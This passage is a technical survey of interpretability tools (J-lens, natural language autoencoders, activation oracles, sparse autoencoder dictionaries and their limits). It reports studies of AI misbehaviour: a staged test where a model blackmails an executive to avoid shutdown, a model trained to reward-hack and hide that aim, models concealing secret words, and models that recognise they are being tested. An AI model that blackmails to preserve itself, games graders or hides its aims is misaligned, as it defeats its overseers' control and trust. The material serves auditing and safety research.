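Nanda, one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, accepts the main claim that models keep intermediate results in a format many of their parts can use. Nanda considers the J-lens a useful approximation to that format, but expects it to miss concepts and raise false alarms, and would use it to suggest hypotheses to test with other methods.

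One of Nanda's concerns is that a general direction for "Frenchness" could contribute to both "France" and "Paris". Swapping countries would then change the capital without any two-step reasoning. The difference in depth is evidence against this for Claude. But in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. They suspect their questions were too easy. They reproduced the results with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words, but not those with poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks experimental error or the weaker model could plausibly explain the failures. The evidence that the J-lens finds steps in reasoning is therefore much stronger for Claude than for other models.

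Another concern is about the finding that removing words such as "fake" from a model's activations can make it misbehave. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. When they removed the directions of 28 tokens like "fake", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing a token's direction may just stop the model from writing that token. A model that has not written "this is a test" may then behave differently, even if it has recognised the test.

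A reader who replied to the review had checked for false alarms when using a J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method that only counts words scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591. The reader called this chance, but the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 is above 0.5, the usual score for guessing.

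The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once or by degrees. In response, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment. They blended the starting lists of numbers for two countries and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the activation in early layers shifted gradually. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The experiment covers only sixteen pairs of countries, but it did not depend on the J-lens and is unusually direct evidence that a model can treat a concept as discrete.

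Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts at once was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. The follow-up suggested that many of the 25 directions belong together. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any point, and one or two at any layer.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, deals with noise in the averaging. Some positions in a text have very noisy Jacobians, and the original J-lens counts them as much as the rest. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group and combines the averages with learned weights. The weights mostly serve to discard groups with poor readouts. It also computes the Jacobian with a change introduced by another variant, the R-lens, and filters out tokens that appear for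 no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary. The R-lens was meant to improve readouts in early layers, so some of the noise there probably comes from the J-lens rather than the model.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

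The J-lens returns only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, although *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends readouts to phrases. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how its items are related. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) write whole paragraphs instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same idea as an SAE, that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. An NLA uses two models, which both begin as copies of the model under study.

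1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description. It has the same layers as the original model up to the one under study, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into a guess at the original.
3. The squared distance between the guess and the original is the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training to reduce it.
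4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because no gradient can pass through its choice of words. For the open models the method was GRPO, as in RLVR, but with a smaller error earning a higher reward in place of a passed check.

Unmodified copies of the model don't work, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance of the activations, where always guessing the average activation would score zero. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. The descriptions kept the style of the summaries throughout, with short paragraphs and bold headings. A penalty on drifting too far during training helps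 keep them readable, because training on reconstruction error alone would allow any code that both models could use.

Researchers can test the descriptions by editing them. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

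In a real audit, NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had concluded from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than those without, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

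A description of something the model never says is harder to check. NLA descriptions mentioned suspicion of being in a test more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after researchers had made the tests more realistic. That is the expected pattern, but nobody can observe the suspicion directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses facts with known answers, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was nearly always better at identifying such facts from NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than from the text itself. The activations therefore contain usable information that the model doesn't report when asked. The model may not have drawn the conclusion itself, though, because the verbalizer is also a trained model and may have drawn it from clues in the activations.

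In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. The NLA's descriptions contained the secret word for most of the models.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

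The description of the rabbit couplet also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations and found that they usually fit the theme of the text. For example, the description of a passage about a dynasty might include a claim about a king the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more often true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and distrust single details.

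The training method explains why false details persist. If the verbalizer mentions the same wrong king whenever it meets a certain kind of historical text, the reconstructor can learn that the king signals that kind of text. The detail then helps rebuild the activation, so training rewards it. This is the central objection of Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that accurate reconstruction shows that a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not that the text is true. They compare NLAs with chains of thought, which can accompany a model's computation without describing it correctly. Showing that edits to a description change the model's behaviour doesn't fully answer the objection, because edits to a private code could also do so.

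The reconstruction score can be misleadingly high, because even mismatched pairs of reconstructed and original activations resemble each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects the similarity of matched pairs for this baseline. If mismatched pairs have an average similarity of 0.6 and the matched pair has 0.8, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. The corrected score still applies to the description as a whole. A description can score well because of one true claim, even if it also contains several false ones that barely lower the score, so the study judges the faithfulness of each claim separately.

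### Readers that answer questions

Other methods train a model to answer questions about an activation. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues took activations from a model following a hidden instruction, called a system prompt. They then trained a second model to answer questions about that instruction from the activations alone. They knew the right answers because they knew the instruction.

Activation Oracles, from Karvonen and colleagues, are trained on more kinds of tasks than LatentQA. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The oracle learns to answer LatentQA's questions and yes-or-no classification questions, and to predict the tokens just before or after an activation. In Predictive Concept Decoders, from Huang and colleagues, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts,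 and a decoder has to answer from that list. A person can inspect the list to see what an answer could have relied on.

| Reader | What goes in | What comes out | What supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | An activation | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Nothing: it comes from the model's own Jacobians |
| Natural Language Autoencoder | An activation | A free description | How well another model can rebuild the activation from the description |
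| LatentQA | Activations and a question | An answer | Known answers about hidden instructions |
| Activation Oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | Known answers of several kinds, and the neighbouring tokens |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | Activations, reduced to a few concepts, and a question | An answer | Predicting the text that follows, then known answers |

Unlike NLAs, these readers are trained against correct answers, but only for facts that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an auditor usually wants to ask about something else, such as a hidden aim, and has to hope that the training carries over. The auditor also has to think of the question, whereas an NLA's output can include subjects that nobody asked about.

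Question-answering readers also invent details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two to make these inventions easier to catch. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate model, not trained for the task, answers questions about the reconstruction, which people can also read. Across six kinds of text, this method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the detail than the best alternative. However, these results measure how well the method recovers what the model has read, and a conclusion the model reached but didn't state may not appear in a reconstruction of the source.

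### Fixed names or free text

A fixed list of names makes it easy to count how often each one appears. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of automatic graders and to hide this aim. They looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 J-lens tokens at the start of each response. The words appeared regularly, even when the user had asked for a recipe or a multiplication, and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Researchers can use the same count to compare a base model with its trained version.

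Free text has no such unit. For the unexpected Russian answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could search the descriptions for names of languages. But a suspicion of being tested can be worded in many ways, so a person or another language model has to judge which descriptions express it, and that judge will make mistakes as well. The verbalizer also picks its words partly at random, so it can describe the same activation differently on a second attempt. A difference between two descriptions may therefore come from the sampling and not from the model under study.

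But a fixed list can only show the concepts on it, and the J-lens's list is the tokenizer's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases that mean "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues found these tokens in the readouts for puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences, and pushing the model away from them made it miss more of the puns. A model with a mainly English vocabulary might represent the same concept, but its J-lens would have no token for it.

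A J-lens is also easier to build than an NLA. Ten passages are almost enough for a J-lens, whereas an NLA requires two more language models and a long training run. Gurnee and colleagues also gave each tool to an automated auditing agent. In Nanda's summary, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining the language switches and at detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Nanda suggests that the word "reward" may be too ambiguous on its own to reveal reward hacking, and is not sure that all the answers the test counted as correct were true.

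## How many concepts are there, and can they all be listed?

Nobody knows how many concepts a large language model represents. The largest well-documented dictionaries have tens of millions of latents for a single layer, and the researchers who trained the biggest one thought it was probably orders of magnitude too small.

### From hundreds of latents to tens of millions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer model. More training data seemed to make the latents sharper, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people actually use.

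In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token. Some of the latents in the larger dictionaries covered new subjects. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. A month later, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens.

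The main open releases since then have covered more layers with narrower dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about a million latents at four layers of each model and up to about 262,000 at every layer. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models with dictionaries of at most 131,072 latents. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents in each of 28 layers of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, for a total of about 5.5 million latents.

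| Work | Model | Latents in the largest dictionary | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | A one-layer test model | 131,072 | The only one |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | One |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | One |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Five Gemma 3 models | About 1 million | Four at full width, all at 262,000 |
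| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models | 131,072 | All |

### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by looking for particular concepts. They gave Sonnet a prompt ending in the concept's name, took the five strongest latents at the last token, and used Sonnet to write a label for each. A person then judged whether any label referred specifically to the concept. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had one for only about 60% of the London boroughs (roughly 19 out of 32), although Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

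The missing concepts were mostly the rare ones. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents, so its threshold was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

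The sample of text also has to contain enough examples. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens will turn up about 1,000 times in 10 billion tokens. The interpretability company Goodfire collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters (*Interpretability infra at frontier scale*). A sample of that size would contain the same concept about 300 times, but it would contain a concept that appears once in a billion tokens only about three times, which is probably too few to learn a reliable direction from.

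Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so ten times as many latents would need about 4.5 times as many tokens. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would be trained on fewer and fewer examples. If every latent needs a fixed number of examples, the data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

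Training compute depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens. Going from 12 million working latents to a billion is an 83-fold increase, and compute would rise about 1,500-fold at the slower rate of data growth and 7,000-fold at the faster one. This rough extrapolation assumes that all the additional latents work.

Training repeatedly on the same activations reduces the number that must be collected, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) therefore treats the number of distinct activations and the total number shown during training, including repeats, as separate variables. Repetition also can't reveal a concept that is missing from the sample.

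Choosing a dictionary's training text more carefully might help more than making the dictionary larger. Sonnet and its dictionaries were trained on very similar text, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether finding a concept depended on how common it was in Sonnet's training data or in the dictionary's. If it depends on the dictionary's data, a much smaller dictionary trained on text about London should find the missing boroughs.

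### Latents that never fire

Making a dictionary larger doesn't help if the extra latents never activate. In the three Sonnet dictionaries, about 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, which left roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million working ones. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the second but had only about four times as many working latents. The GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues was half the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary but had more working latents, about 15 million, because only 7% were dead. Dead latents are therefore mostly a training problem, and are weak evidence of how many concepts a model has.

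Both teams counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens. A working latent for a concept that appears on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of being counted as dead. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%. A dictionary large enough to cover such rare concepts would have to be tested on many more tokens.

A latent that activates may still not match a concept. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used artificial data with 16,384 known features and trained dictionaries with the same number of latents. Its method left an average of 0.33 latents dead over three runs, but scored 0.90 out of 1 for recovering the true features. A competing method had only two dead latents and recovered the features less well. Shi and colleagues also say that the number of active latents measures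 how much of a dictionary is in use, and that further tests are needed to show whether those latents match the model's concepts.

Some latents activate so often that they can hardly stand for anything specific. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for frequent activation, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that latents that activate less often tend to be somewhat easier to interpret.

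### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% was missing from the reconstructions. Some of the missing part may belong to concepts that a larger dictionary would find. Gao and colleagues estimated how much by training many dictionaries on GPT-4 and fitting a formula to the unexplained share, where n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token:

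unexplained share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For a fixed k in the range studied, the first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, while the second term doesn't depend on n. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 23% for 16 million latents, 20% for a billion and 18% for an infinitely large dictionary. Doubling the number of active latents reduces the second term by only about 6%. The figure for a billion latents is an extrapolation well beyond the dictionaries used to fit the formula, but making dictionaries larger clearly has diminishing returns.

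It is unclear what the remaining 18% consists of. Gao and colleagues suggest that it could be noise or structure that a sum of a few directions doesn't capture. If it's noise, a list of concepts loses nothing by omitting it. According to McDougall and colleagues, measuring how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice is still an open problem.

A dictionary's score depends heavily on the measure used. When the GPT-4 dictionary's reconstructions replace the original activations, the model performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Yet the same dictionary scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Setting it to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

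The share of variance can also mislead, because a few activations are far larger than the rest and can dominate the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) remeasured the error of 44 released dictionaries, both in total and for the part it calls content. For one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the two figures were close, at 22.6% and 23.8% unexplained. But one *Qwen-Scope* dictionary, tested on all activations, had a larger total error than always guessing the average. Its developers had filtered out unusually large activations, so the poor result probably comes from a few activations of a kind the dictionary wasn't built for.

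A small change in explained variance may have a considerable effect on the model's predictions. When He and colleagues raised the target number of active latents from 80 to 160, the share of variance explained barely changed, but the model's predictions generally became more accurate. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

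### Every layer needs its own dictionary

All the figures for Sonnet and GPT-4 come from one layer of each. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding every concept in every layer of Sonnet with their method would take much more computing power than training Sonnet. Google DeepMind reports that McDougall and colleagues had to store about 110 petabytes of data and train more than a trillion parameters in total to cover a whole family of models, even with modest dictionaries.

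Adding up the latents of all layers overcounts concepts. The largest model in *Qwen-Scope* with ordinary, undivided MLPs has 64 layers with about 82,000 latents each, or 5.2 million in total. Many of these are probably repeats, because the residual stream carries information from layer to layer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, found that dictionaries for nearby layers were highly similar in meaning.

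Studying the layers separately can also miss concepts. A model may build up a concept through additions at several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream sums these contributions, which helps, but a dictionary for the middle layer still can't include those from later layers.

A crosscoder addresses both problems by learning one shared dictionary for several layers. McDougall and colleagues first tried to build crosscoders by joining single-layer dictionaries, but many latents from different layers represented nearly the same concept. They then skipped any latent that closely matched one they had already chosen. The number of parameters in a crosscoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers takes about four times the memory. Their released crosscoders cover four layers of each model.

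### Labelling millions of latents

Each concept in a list also needs a name. At an illustrative price of one cent per label, labelling 34 million latents would cost $340,000 for one layer, or about $120,000 without the dead ones. Labelling dictionaries of the same size for 64 layers would cost almost $22 million, including the dead ones. A large company could therefore afford to label at least one layer, but checking the labels is harder than writing them.

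*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system in which language models label latents and then score the labels. It introduces five scoring methods that cost less to run than the previous best one. One judges a label by the effect of changing the latent's strength, and it explained some latents that the other methods had missed. The labels also confirmed that latents are much easier to interpret than neurons.

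A label's precision is the share of the activations it predicts that really occur, and its recall is the share of real activations that it predicts. Gao and colleagues measured both for GPT-2 small, using labels made of short token patterns, which take little compute to check. One label had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was nearly always right when it predicted an activation but missed almost half of them. Another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which makes it practically useless. They didn't measure precision for labels in ordinary English because it would have taken too much compute, since a large model has to predict a latent's strength across a lot of text.

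Larger dictionaries make latents harder to label accurately. Their latents tend to be more specific, so a label that is too broad becomes a more serious error. Labels based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly can also be too narrow. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, most of the text that activates the latent Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge has nothing to do with the bridge.

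McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries did not score noticeably worse on interpretability. But they tested each label separately, by having a model use it to sort passages. If 90% of the labels in a dictionary with 12 million working latents were correct, 1.2 million would still be wrong, and a user would not know which ones.

### Is a finite list possible?

Even unlimited computing power might not produce a complete list of concepts. People constantly form new concepts by combining old ones, such as a toy lion, a toy lion with one ear, and a museum of toy lions with one ear. This can continue indefinitely, so any finite list will leave some out.

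But a list might need to include only the parts from which concepts are built. Bricken and colleagues suggest that models have a "basic set" of directions that they combine into more complex ones. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A thousand parts can form about 166 million groups of three. The missing London boroughs may therefore still be represented in the reconstructions by combinations of other latents, such as one for south London and one for a local landmark. Researchers could test this by training a classifier on all the active latents to tell the missing boroughs apart.

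Knowing every feature would not be enough to understand every combination of them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the sentence "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", where the model might remove features such as "ferocious" and "large" from "lion" and add ones such as "cuddly". Someone who had only the entries for "toy" and "lion" would not know which features to remove. Word order poses a similar problem, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same parts. A finite dictionary could describe an unlimited number of thoughts, but only with rules for combining its entries, which an SAE doesn't provide.

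The part of the activations that dictionaries leave unexplained is also some evidence against a simple list of parts. If a few directions from a large enough dictionary could make up every activation except for noise, the unexplained share should shrink to just the noise as dictionaries grow. The fit for GPT-4 suggests that some share stays unexplained however large the dictionary is, but that remainder could be noise, so there may still be a finite set of parts.

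### Coverage for a narrow purpose

Most uses of a dictionary don't require a complete list. A developer who wants to detect insecure code needs the latents for security flaws, not those for London boroughs. Finding candidates can also be cheap. Labelling the five strongest latents for each of 1,000 relevant concepts takes 5,000 labels, which cost $50 at a cent each. He et al. found candidate latents for refusal from one harmful request and the refusal that followed, and some of those latents could make the model refuse.

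But one example doesn't show that the latents cover every kind of refusal. A useful test of coverage would start with a list of concepts written before anyone looks at the dictionary, with examples of each in different wordings, languages and contexts. It would also need near misses, such as safe code that resembles insecure code. Gao and colleagues did something similar with 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer, and larger dictionaries generally did better. They caution that this test assumes the researchers chose concepts that are natural for the model.

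The number of test examples limits how strong a claim about coverage can be. If a set of latents detects all of 300 independent examples of insecure code, we can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 examples without a miss. Both limits apply only to code like the code in the test.

The developer should also train a classifier on the full activations and compare it with one that uses only the latents. If the first detects flaws that the second misses, the relevant information is in the part the dictionary leaves out. If both miss them, the model may not represent those flaws at that layer, and the developer would have to try another layer before concluding that it doesn't represent them at all.

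This standard doesn't work for an auditor looking for problems nobody has thought of, because there is no list to test against. If the problem involves a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, even the largest dictionaries probably have no latent for it, although a combination of other latents might still reveal it.

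## Is there one correct set of concepts?

Counting a model's concepts only makes sense if there is a definite set to count. Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of a model often contain different latents, even when they reconstruct the activations equally well. Some of the difference comes from dictionary size and some from the random seed used in training. Some may come from the model itself, because not every concept seems to have a single direction.

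### One latent becomes several

Larger dictionaries often replace a general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent responds to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lowercase l. They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may suit a given task.

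To detect splits automatically, they trained a classifier for each first letter on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split.

### A general latent with a hole in it

Chanin and colleagues also found a kind of splitting that is harder to notice, which they call feature absorption. A latent seems to represent a general concept but doesn't activate in a few cases, where a more specific latent represents that concept instead.

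The L1 penalty encourages this. Let f be the direction for "starts with S" and g the direction for the word "short", perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. At the token "short" both concepts are present at strength 1, so the activation is f + g. At other words starting with S, only f is present. Two dictionaries with two latents each can reconstruct all of these activations exactly:

- With latents along f and g, the token "short" activates both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2.
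- With latents along f and the merged direction (f + g)/√2, the token "short" activates only the merged latent, at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41.

At every other S word, both dictionaries use f alone and have a penalty of 1, so the dictionary with the merged latent has the lower loss and training favours it. The encoder only needs the row f − g for the general latent, which gives 1 when f is present alone and 0 at "short". If one S word in a hundred is "short", the average penalty per S word falls from 1.01 to about 1.004. The reduction is tiny, but nothing in the loss opposes it. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the penalty at "short" falls further, from 2 to 1, because they let the merged column be longer than 1. A limit on the number of active latents creates the same pressure, since the merged latent replaces two.

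This only works because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. In one such example, the general feature's latent had a strength of 1 when that feature was alone and 0.67 when both were present.

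A dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B contains a real example. One latent detects tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a classifier for "starts with S". That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing it had no significant effect when the researchers first took the S component out of its direction.

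Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption matters most for monitoring, because a latent for insecure code could fail to activate on one particular flaw, and someone checking only the examples that activate it most strongly would not notice.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss so that a silent general latent becomes costly. Their SAE contains several dictionaries nested like Russian dolls, and each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. For Gemma 2 2B they used five sizes:

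loss = ‖x − x̂(2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(6,144)‖² + ‖x − x̂(14,336)‖² + ‖x − x̂(30,720)‖² + ‖x − x̂(65,536)‖²

Here x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also has a term to revive dead latents. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. At the token "short", the smallest dictionary can't use the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent is active, the squared error is 1, because only g is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption now raises the loss, so the early latents have to stay general.

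With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words had stopped responding to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still responded to the name.

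Nesting makes reconstruction somewhat worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and increases training time by about 50%. These drawbacks seem modest for such a large drop in absorption. But the researcher has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and the loss doesn't prevent absorption when a general latent and a specific one first become available in the same dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

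### Do SAEs find canonical units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs for GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and compared two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

One test of completeness adds a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the new latent duplicates it. Cosine similarity predicted the result fairly well, so latents could be sorted without testing every combination. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these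 responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one.

The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, but making them larger caused a different problem. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape by using two at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although "blue" and "square" are the simpler units.

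Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and described each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents with about four entries. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the labels of a latent's entries picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

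This shows that latents share components, but it is weaker evidence that the model has no unit for Einstein. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. The model may also store Einstein close to other scientists, which would make the Einstein direction point partly towards "scientist" even if the SAE had merged nothing.

### The same data from different random starts

An SAE's matrices start as random numbers. If there were one best dictionary and training reliably found it, those starting numbers wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, for one layer's MLP in the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the starting numbers.

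The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used a standard algorithm that matches each latent with a different one in the other dictionary and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder's directions and the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

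They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs and seemed to be levelling off well above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of about 0.1, responds to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. So a single training run probably misses many meaningful latents, although shared latents had better labels on average. More training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, so the move to TopK seems to have reduced reproducibility somewhat.

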